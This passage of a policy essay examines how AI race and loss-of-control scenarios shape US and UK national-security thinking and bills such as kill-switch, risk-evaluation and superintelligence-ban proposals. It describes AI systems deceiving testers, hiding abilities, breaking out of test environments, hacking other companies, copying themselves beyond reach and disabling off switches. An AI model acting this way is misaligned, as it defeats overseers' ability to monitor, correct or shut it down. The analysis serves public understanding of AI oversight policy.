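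Researchers could count these futures properly by taking every hearing that mentions AI, whatever its title, and coding each member's remarks for the events they describe, much as Chueri and Törnberg did on the subject of work. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset built from official transcripts, covers 16,130 hearings over 20 years and separates members' questions from witnesses' answers, but it stops in April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Official transcripts also come out between two months and two years after a hearing (the record of Blumenthal's exchange with Altman was not printed until 2024), so a full count for 2026 may not be possible before 2028.

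## What AI scenarios do national-security officials use?

National-security officials and their advisers mostly use two accounts of advanced AI, the race narrative and loss of control. These can lead to opposite advice. In March 2024, consultants to the US State Department warned that countries might start an arms race to build AGI. In November of that year, a congressional commission asked for funding to win such a race.

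### The race narrative and an American AGI programme

In full, the race narrative goes roughly like this:

1. AGI would make the country that has it far more powerful than any other.
2. The first country to build it would keep that advantage, because its rivals could not catch up.
3. China is trying to build it first.
4. The United States must therefore build it before China does.

Critics mostly dispute the second and third steps. The United States built the first atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. People who expect a lasting lead reply that AGI, unlike a bomb, could help design its successors, so a lead of a few months might keep growing. That depends on how fast AI can improve itself, which nobody knows. The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that the winner could control the AGI it had built.

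The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report every year on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They wanted the government to offer multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Neither measure addresses how to keep AGI under control.

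The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but added that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that merely equalled people would meet only the first half of the definition, so Congress could not tell when the programme had succeeded.

The evidence for the commission's recommendation to race towards AGI is thin. The commission held six public hearings in 2024, one of them on emerging technologies, and heard 59 witnesses. It concluded that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, especially where moving first brings an advantage. It also found that China was investing heavily in AI for economic growth and military use. But a country can want to lead in AI without trying to build AGI. The commission's report runs to almost 800 pages and mentions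 AGI only in the recommendation. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but neither he nor the commission published evidence for this.

They also found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. This doesn't refute them, because a country that is ahead can still be overtaken, but it makes a wartime programme look less urgent. An American programme might also persuade Chinese leaders that they were in a race, and so make the third step true.

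In 2025, members of Congress repeated the comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project without mentioning an awkward part of the project's history. Scientists in the United States had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had discovered that the Germans were nowhere near building one, but the Americans continued the project.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a different objection. It argues that the story of a race gives governments an excuse to do nothing while existing AI systems affect people's lives, and that the Biden and Trump administrations both helped American AI firms get ahead. The commission's plan would have sent public money to such firms, which is a good reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't make any of its premises false.

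### Computing power and the "Super Intelligence Force"

A more modest version of the race narrative doesn't depend on AGI. It assumes only that AI will keep making armies and economies stronger, and that it is better for democracies to have more of it than China. David Feith, a former State Department official now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, presented this version to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026. In his statement, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he discussed strikes on individual commanders, such as Israel's on the first night of its 2025 war with Iran, and governments that can track each citizen's voice, purchases and movements. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence in the body of the statement. A footnote quotes Vladimir Putin's remark about ruling the world, which Viscount Camrose had reluctantly quoted to the Lords that January.

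Feith argued that computing power would probably decide the contest. He said Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from its Chinese rival Huawei. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the US total of 6.89 million. He wanted Congress to tighten export controls to keep this lead. Chinese firms could still rent American chips through the cloud, and for months their foreign subsidiaries had apparently been able to buy the best ones through a gap in the rules.

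Critics of the controls say they push China to develop its own technology. He replied that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls. Those examples show that China doesn't need a push, but controls could still speed up its efforts. He also took Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs that the controls were having an effect. Yet he cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, which suggests that many chips were still getting through.

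President Trump's administration has used the race narrative while loosening some of these controls. In July 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, and that December it approved the more capable H200. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He wrote that it was meant to keep the country ahead in a technology that "many say" matters more than the Industrial Revolution did. Trump borrowed this claim without naming a source, as John Moolenaar did with "As many have said".

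Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains that Trump had been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", so the task force's name does not necessarily mean that it was set up to prepare for machines far smarter than people. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that Clayton would lead it jointly with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump asked the task force to protect Americans' interests and to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. The reported announcement did not mention loss of control of AI.

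### Loss of control at the State Department and MI5

The argument about loss of control starts with companies building AI systems that can plan and act with less and less supervision. A House of Lords Library briefing for the January 2026 debate describes two ways this could go wrong. In the passive version, people gradually stop supervising the systems properly, much as the British government's 2023 discussion paper described. In the active version, an AI system undermines its supervisors, perhaps by lying or hiding its abilities during tests. It might do so because someone designed it to, or because its goals differ from those its developers intended.

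Critics mostly dispute the last step of the active version, which is that an AI system able to escape control would try to. The Library reported that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control, though some of the necessary abilities were improving. The experts disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a serious risk. Six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the active version harder to dismiss.

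The State Department paid for *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a study that warned of two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control, in which a system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris ran Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, left Gladstone before the study was published to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, and later testified about two AI races at a June 2025 hearing.

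The State Department commissioned the study, but Gladstone had helped to create the demand for it. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, the brothers began briefing officials in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another department's job. The brothers eventually found a State Department bureau that deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. After more briefings, the bureau invited bids for a report, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The report's first page states that its views are not those of the government, and the department did not answer TIME's questions about it.

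Gladstone spent 13 months on the study and spoke to more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and AI companies. The executive summary lists 14 sources. Two are parts of an earlier Gladstone study and one is an academic paper. The other 11 are statements by AI companies and their staff, or news stories about them, including two about the extinction statement. Much of the study's published support therefore came from the developers whose warnings Sunak and Guterres had cited.

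The study also argued that companies racing one another to AGI have a strong incentive to spend on making their systems more capable, and much less incentive to spend on safety. It warned that someone might steal a dangerous model, or that its developers might lose control of it. The study called for a wide margin of safety because the worst outcomes would be irreversible, although it described the timing and degree of the risk as "highly uncertain".

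The report proposed that Congress ban companies from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new agency would set the limit, perhaps just above what OpenAI had used for GPT-4, a level that developers have long since passed. The agency would also license less powerful models. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt such a ban without an outside shock. Like the commission, the report compared AGI to nuclear weapons, but it called for an international agency to prevent an arms race.

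Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, was far more guarded. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) turned to AI only after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He began with people who misuse it, such as terrorists looking for targets and states interfering in elections. He then described how MI5 used AI, for instance to find a picture of a gun among many images. After that, he said MI5 also needed to "scope out the next frontier", meaning possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

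He immediately qualified this, saying he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of "hype and scare-mongering". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was on the whole an optimist about technology. But as AI became more capable, he said, people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about what defending the country might involve in the years ahead. He added that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm", and ended by saying, "We're on the case."

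Peers who later quoted McCallum were citing a decision to study a risk. He did not say that any AI system had evaded control, that one soon would, or that it could kill everyone. The British government was at an early stage of studying the risk. It had commissioned the research organisation RAND to look into loss-of-control emergencies, and in July 2025, three months before his speech, RAND was still recommending that governments and developers agree on a definition of "loss of control".

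### Buchanan and the case for buying time

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, combined parts of both accounts. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. In March 2025, six weeks after leaving the White House, he defended the administration's record to Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. He said the administration had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. He called limiting China's access to chips a "robustly good thing" it could do early to gain room to act, and said new institutions such as the US AI Safety Institute would help its successors manage the technology.

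Klein complained that officials kept saying perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but became vague when asked what to do about it. Buchanan replied that it was consistent to expect AGI soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. That is a fair reason not to have detailed rules, since nobody knew what the systems would be like, but it is less convincing as a defence of having so little to propose, because extra time is valuable only if someone uses it.

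Buchanan made much the same point later that year in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, where he said that a lead in computing power "buys us time" and that a country that wasted that time would get "zero points". By then he was mainly thinking of getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He feared that America would repeat the mistake of Britain and France, which invented the tank but let Germany work out how to use it. He added that he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence or to give up its lead in AI.

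He also said that the chip controls made sense whether or not anyone believed in AGI. When the administration introduced them in 2022, it justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and he insisted that this justification was entirely true. But he and a few colleagues had come to the White House already convinced that computing power would make AI far more capable. A scenario can therefore influence a policy even when officials don't cite it.

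Export controls appeal to supporters of both accounts. Feith wanted them to keep America ahead, while Gladstone wanted them as a first step towards slowing everyone down. An official who supports export controls could hold either view or neither.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Officials may have seen intelligence that they are not allowed to describe, so a weak public argument may or may not have strong evidence behind it. The US-China commission received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex. The commissioners gave no indication that an annex contains evidence, missing from the published report, that China is racing towards AGI. The briefing topics they gave as examples include Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's overhead surveillance, but not AI.

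Secret evidence has misled people before. In the late 1950s American politicians and officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, a claim voters had no way of checking. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was well ahead.

How much trust officials deserve depends on what they are claiming. Spies can learn things that nobody else can about Chinese leaders' plans or chip smuggling. They have much less of an advantage in judging whether people could control a superintelligence, because companies and universities do most of the relevant research. The AI Security Institute is a partial exception, since companies let it test their models.

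Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced about AGI because of a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve with more computing power, and the release of GPT-3 the same year. Anyone could read the paper and agree or disagree with his conclusion. His account differs from the title of Klein's interview with him, which suggests that the government had secret knowledge of AGI.

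McCallum gave specific figures for other threats, such as 19 late-stage terrorist plots disrupted since the start of 2020 and more than 20 potentially lethal Iranian-backed plots in a year. These figures could only have come from secret casework, and listeners could not verify them. But he gave no case, number or date for AI systems evading control. MI5 could be hiding something, but his wording suggests that it had only begun to study the question.

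Right after discussing AI, McCallum acknowledged that courts had rightly criticised MI5. He said that an agency whose best work happens out of sight has an extra duty to meet the highest standards in what it submits to judges. Judges do not examine the annual speech in which he discussed AI.

Feith's claims are easier to test because he cited published estimates, though one comes from an article arguing that the export controls should stay. The smuggling estimates range from the equivalent of 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.6 million, so even public evidence can leave much doubt. Clayton oversees the American intelligence agencies, and the Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, so if the force says that China is catching up, outsiders may be unable to check the claim.

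## Which bills were written around an AI catastrophe scenario?

Since 2023, members of Congress have written bills about AI launching nuclear weapons, AI deceiving its developers, and AI improving itself too fast for anyone to supervise. None had become law by early December 2026, although Congress has enacted a weaker version of the nuclear proposal.

### How drafters turn a scenario into law

A speaker can warn that humanity may lose control of AI without saying who should prevent it, but the drafters of a law have to decide who must obey it, what event triggers it, what it requires or forbids, and who will enforce it.

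In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, explains that his bill concerns the possibility of AI becoming a "creature" with its own objectives, not AI as a tool in human hands. Legislating for this scenario is difficult because Congress cannot fine the AI itself. A law has to bind the people who might create it, and must do so before anyone knows whether they will.

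Suppose a legislator bases a bill on the imaginary Larkfield Institute story, in which an AI system copies itself beyond anyone's reach. The bill could forbid companies to let that happen, but a court would hear the case only after the copies had spread. It could require companies to test whether a model can copy itself before they release it, but the system might escape during the test. Or it could require companies to keep a way to switch their models off, but that would not stop copies running on somebody else's computers.

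### The nuclear launch bill of 2023

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in the Senate on 1 May 2023, with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the House version. LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* lists Ken Buck, a Republican, and Jill Tokuda among its other sponsors. Tokuda later asked about Russia or China losing control of AI. Markey wanted to ensure that only humans, "not robots", could launch nuclear weapons, according to the Framingham Source. Lieu said members of Congress had a duty to show "responsible foresight".

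The U.S. Congress' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. In practice, the ban would have applied to the Pentagon, but it would not have stopped the Pentagon from developing such a system. The sponsors named no enforcer and set no penalty, relying on Congress's general control of public spending.

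The bill also includes a statement that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but the sponsors put it under "sense of Congress", a heading for opinions that have no legal force.

The sponsors quoted an existing Pentagon policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Putting the rule into law would mainly have made it more durable, since a new administration can replace a policy document on its own but needs Congress to repeal a law.

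The Pentagon's policy covered more than the bill did in one respect. Its promise about "informing" decisions at least addresses the danger that a president will act on an AI system's mistaken warning of an attack, which seems likelier than a general handing the launch codes to a computer. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. If an AI system made a similar mistake and a president believed it, the president would still choose the targets and the time. That would meet the sponsors' definition of human control, so the launch would not break the spending ban.

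### From a spending ban to a sentence agreed with China

The Senate bill went to the Armed Services Committee, and the House bill went to the House Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees. Neither chamber passed its bill, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* as defunct.

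Markey had also offered a version of the ban in 2023 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, Fox News reported. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often try to attach proposals that would never get a vote on their own. The ban did not become law, but the defence act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024, contains a milder provision with no spending ban. Under that provision, it is US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

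A month earlier, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping had met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The sponsors of the 2023 bill had cited a national commission's advice to seek such commitments from Russia and China, and the Lima statement met at least half of that advice by including China. However, it was a single sentence in an account of the meeting, and it did not define control, give either country a way to check on the other, or cover warning systems.

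In June 2026 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, tried again with the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act. He timed it for that year's defence bill, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). The nuclear provision is now one of many, including rules on lethal strikes and domestic surveillance. His office says it would forbid removing a human from the chain of decisions for "initiating or terminating" the use of nuclear weapons. A "chain" of decisions arguably covers more than the choice of target and time, which is what the 2023 bill covered.

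### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on superintelligence

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led the 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman, introduced a bill that covers loss of control on 29 September 2025. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to anyone who trains an AI system with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

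The department would measure how likely each system was to escape control, deceive its operators or cause other harm. Within 360 days of the law taking effect, it would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, it would also have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization is a surprising option to find in a Republican senator's bill, though the bill would only require the government to consider it.

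A developer can meet the bill's conditions for release by joining the programme and supplying what the department asks for, without having to pass the tests. If a model tried to deceive its testers in every trial, the department would report this to the company and could recommend ways of containing it, but the bill would not let it stop the release. The senators were asking for evidence that Congress could act on later. That is reasonable if a dangerous model is several years away, but not if one is already in testing.

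The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the referral was still the latest action in the summer of 2026.

### The bills that followed the 2026 hacking incidents

Congress wrote bills faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would apply to companies that make at least $500 million a year, according to a Politico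 report reproduced by Lieu's office. These companies would also have to report serious incidents and keep the records that investigators would need.

Supporters included ControlAI, the campaign group that helped Lord Fairfax with his speech, and the AI Policy Network, Mark Beall's organisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). His committee decides what happens to many technology bills, so his support matters more than most members'.

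The revenue threshold is easy to check, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A kill switch is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time and the company still has the system in its own data centres. Moran addressed the need to notice danger in time in a separate bill. According to PYMNTS, companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight, and the department would have to inform Congress of the worst ones within 48 hours.

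In early September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the most drastic remedy, a ban on superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The bill they unveiled on 23 September would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

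Don Beyer, who had also sponsored the nuclear bill, wrote the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) with fellow Democrat Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs justified the bill by citing events rather than a forecast. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The three published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December.

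Their draft comes closest to dealing with recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that Andy Burnham described to MPs that autumn. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) concluded in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips and computing time, while companies and officials could argue for months about whether a model had become 10% or 40% more capable.

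Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally. Hawley and Blumenthal's ban applies only when a model leaves its developer's custody, so it would not cover a company that uses a dangerous model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. In September, Dario Amodei had said that a swarm of AI agents might become able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he was right, the act's other safeguards would take effect too late, leaving only the emergency powers.

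Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had written that he had been hearing about an existential threat to humankind for years, and had called the loss of control of "rogue collusive AI agents" science fiction come to life. His bill would create a licensing system in which independent organisations test advanced models and companies need approval before releasing them. Requiring approval before release fits the worry about dangerous products better than the worry about agents that break out during a company's own tests, since those agents have not been released.

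| Bill | Who must obey | When it applies | What it requires or forbids | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch Act (2023) | The federal government | Using an autonomous system to launch nuclear weapons or pick their targets | No spending without meaningful human control | Nobody named |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers that train with over 10²⁶ operations | Development and release | Join a testing programme and hand over information | Energy Department |
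| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Developers earning at least $500 million a year | At all times, with orders if a system could cause catastrophe | Be able to slow or stop models, and obey orders to do so | Homeland Security |
| Superintelligence ban (2026) | The AI industry | Development of superintelligence | A permanent ban | A new AI department |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Frontier developers | Before internal use or release, and during development | Meet safety standards and any limits on growth | Commerce Department |
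| MONITOR Act (2026) | Frontier developers | Before release | Obtain approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. A third proposal, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would also create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards.

Progress beyond drafting has been slow. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had got through House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control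 Congress from January, so sponsors who published their bills in December probably plan to do that.

### The British proposals

MPs have taken up two of the same ideas. Amendment NC12 ("NC" means "new clause") concerns emergency shutdown, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has put his name to an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Neither has become law. Backbench bills seldom pass without the government's help, and the only bill Burnham promised the Liaison Committee in November was about the cyber-security of essential services. A new clause in a bill that ministers already want is more likely to be debated, and Markey turned to the defence bill for much the same reason. A government with a majority can still vote the clause down.

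Someone has to decide when an emergency power applies. A minister who acts on suspicion could switch off systems that hospitals and banks rely on, but waiting for proof may give the AI system time to spread. American drafters face the same choice. Lieu and Moran set the threshold at what a system *can* do, which allows early action but would also let an official shut down a model that has caused no harm.

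### Do these bills forbid things that nobody plans to do?

Critics can fairly ask why Congress should spend time forbidding things nobody intends to do. The objection applies most strongly to the nuclear bill, because the Pentagon had already promised to keep people in charge and no official was proposing otherwise.

Some people did want automation, though. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders, but officers still had a part in it. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed an automated response system based on AI because new missiles would leave a president too little time to decide, a pressure that is likely to grow.

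A ban is also easiest to agree on before anyone depends on what it forbids. Once an air force has bought an automated system, officers have been trained to use it, a contractor has a factory to protect, and a rival may have a similar system. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had started using them in war, through a protocol to the same weapons convention that Markey's bill cites.

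The reply works because the Pentagon loses nothing it wanted if the critics are right, and the ban might prevent a nuclear war if they are wrong. But a ban with so little downside may also have little effect. A future Congress frightened by a Chinese system could repeal it in a week, and members who had voted for it might feel that they had dealt with AI and nuclear weapons even though they had left out false alarms. The ban would also take up Congress's time, which seems scarce given the 11 bills waiting for the House floor.

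None of this helps Sanders and Casar, because companies do plan to build superintelligence. In an appeal that Hashim and colleagues quoted in December, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman began a sentence with "As we approach superintelligence". A permanent ban would stop something that rich companies badly want, and would give up any medicines and discoveries it might have produced. Believers in the race narrative would add that China might build it instead. Sanders and Casar therefore can't defend their ban as a precaution that sacrifices little, and have to show that the danger is great enough to justify it.

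The objection that nobody plans to lose control of an AI system also has little force against the bills on loss of control. Nobody plans to crash an airliner either, and aviation law works by requiring inspections, reports and trained crews rather than by forbidding crashes. Most of the 2026 bills take that approach.

### Words that are hard to define in law

A law that imposes penalties needs precise wording because American courts can strike it down if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A company facing a fine of $1 million a day would have a strong reason to challenge a vague law.

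Hawley and Blumenthal define a superintelligence as a system that can work independently for long stretches, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". Matching people in most domains is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. The escape requirement is a bigger problem because it makes danger part of the definition. A company could argue that its system was safe and therefore not a superintelligence, however capable it was. To apply the term, the government would have to prove that the system was dangerous in this way, and experts have been arguing since 2023 about whether AI could be.

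Their definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", by contrast, is too broad. It includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or pursues unintended goals. This would cover both an agent that disables its own off switch and a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when its operator asked for two. If testers counted both, they would report a great many losses of control, and Congress would learn very little from the reports.

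Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with state laws. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" does not require anyone to have been harmed, but unlike the state laws, it leaves out models that use deception to evade their developers' controls. A company that catches its model doing this could therefore have a reportable incident under state law but not under the federal draft.

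Raja Krishnamoorthi told a June 2025 hearing that his AGI Safety Act would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He does not appear to have introduced the bill's text, so the proposal can be only partly analyzed. The duty would presumably fall on developers and apply once a system counted as AGI, but he did not say who would enforce it.

People disagree about abortion, blasphemy and how much the rich owe the poor, so a court would first have to decide whose values counted. Even if Congress listed the values, nobody can reliably tell whether a system holds them or merely behaves well when it detects a test. Obeying the law is a clearer standard, but many laws depend on what a person intended or knew, and judges would have to work out what that means for a machine. A system could also obey every existing law and still leave people unable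 to correct it, because no legislature has made that a crime.

Drafters avoid these problems by using things they can count. Hawley and Blumenthal mention superintelligence many times, but the duty to join their programme depends on the 10²⁶ operations, a number a company can calculate before it starts training. This threshold fits the scenario poorly. It would cover a weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but not a model that excels at hacking and was trained with 9 × 10²⁵. Methods also improve, so a system below the threshold in 2027 may be able to do what only systems above it could do in 2025. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

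The SAFE AI Act would leave more of this to officials, who would set the safety standards and could revise them as the technology changed. Congress would therefore not have to write a fixed number into law. Members could also vote for the bill without agreeing on how much human oversight is "meaningful", and the companies would then argue that question with the Commerce Department.

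## How do scenarios reach officials in Washington?

When Nathaniel Moran announced the kill switch bill with Ted Lieu in July 2026, no member of the House appeared to have a personal aide who worked only on AI. Moran set out to hire one that October, according to Irwin's *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is staffing up* (2026). In other offices, the aide who handles AI also covers several other subjects. Members therefore depend on brokers, the people and organisations that select scenarios, shorten them and deliver them to officials. Some brokers pay the salaries of staff in congressional offices. Others write reports, testify, lobby for companies or train aides.

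### The shortage of technical staff

Irwin explains that technical knowledge usually starts with committee staff, who brief the committee's members. Each member's own aides then adapt the briefing to the member's priorities. A scenario can lose its caveats at either step. The majority party hires most of the committee experts, so Democrats will choose them when they take over in January. Outside groups adjust quickly to such changes. Two days after the midterms, the industry coalition Chamber of Progress was already asking the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

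Congress used to have more experts of its own. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports in 23 years under a board of 12 legislators balanced between the parties. Congress closed the office in 1995, when Newt Gingrich's Republicans were cutting back government. The office cost $22 million a year at the end, and a replacement would now cost closer to $100 million, according to an estimate in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Since 2019 a team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has done some of the same work, and it has grown from 49 people to more than 100.

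Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, told Transformer that aides come to him saying their boss "wants to do something on AI", without further direction. Whoever advises such an aide has a good chance of deciding which AI scenario the member of Congress worries about.

As a congressional aide, Travis Moore was working out a congressman's position on a cybersecurity bill and found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions. He asked a big technology company instead, and doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable", he told the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon for *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023). Moore later founded TechCongress, which pays technologists to work in congressional offices.

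### How a fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began placing fellows in 2022, runs a larger programme than TechCongress. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's description of the 2027 fellowship. From January to March, fellows learn remotely how the government works and how to write policy memos, then meet dozens of technology experts over a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach the offices and think tanks they want to join. Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, and most fellows get several offers. Horizon then pays the salary, $130,000 a year for a standard fellow, while the host directs the work.

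Horizon chooses and trains the fellows but does not assign them to offices. A fellow who brings a scenario to an office could have learned of it in the training, from the experts at the weekend, or through years of earlier reading. The office may also have wanted that fellow because its senator was already worried about AI.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship programme is growing fast. According to a January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and would place another 35 that year. By July, Horizon reported that over 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. An office that hires a former fellow pays the salary itself, so the person no longer counts as outside-funded staff but keeps the same contacts and opinions.

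Outside funding for fellows is common on Capitol Hill. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon among many programmes, including one run by the Geological Society of America. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026. According to its *Where They're Serving*, their subjects range from export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee to data privacy in Ron Wyden's office. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that TechCongress no longer took corporate money, and that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was a "red flag".

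### Politico's investigation of Horizon

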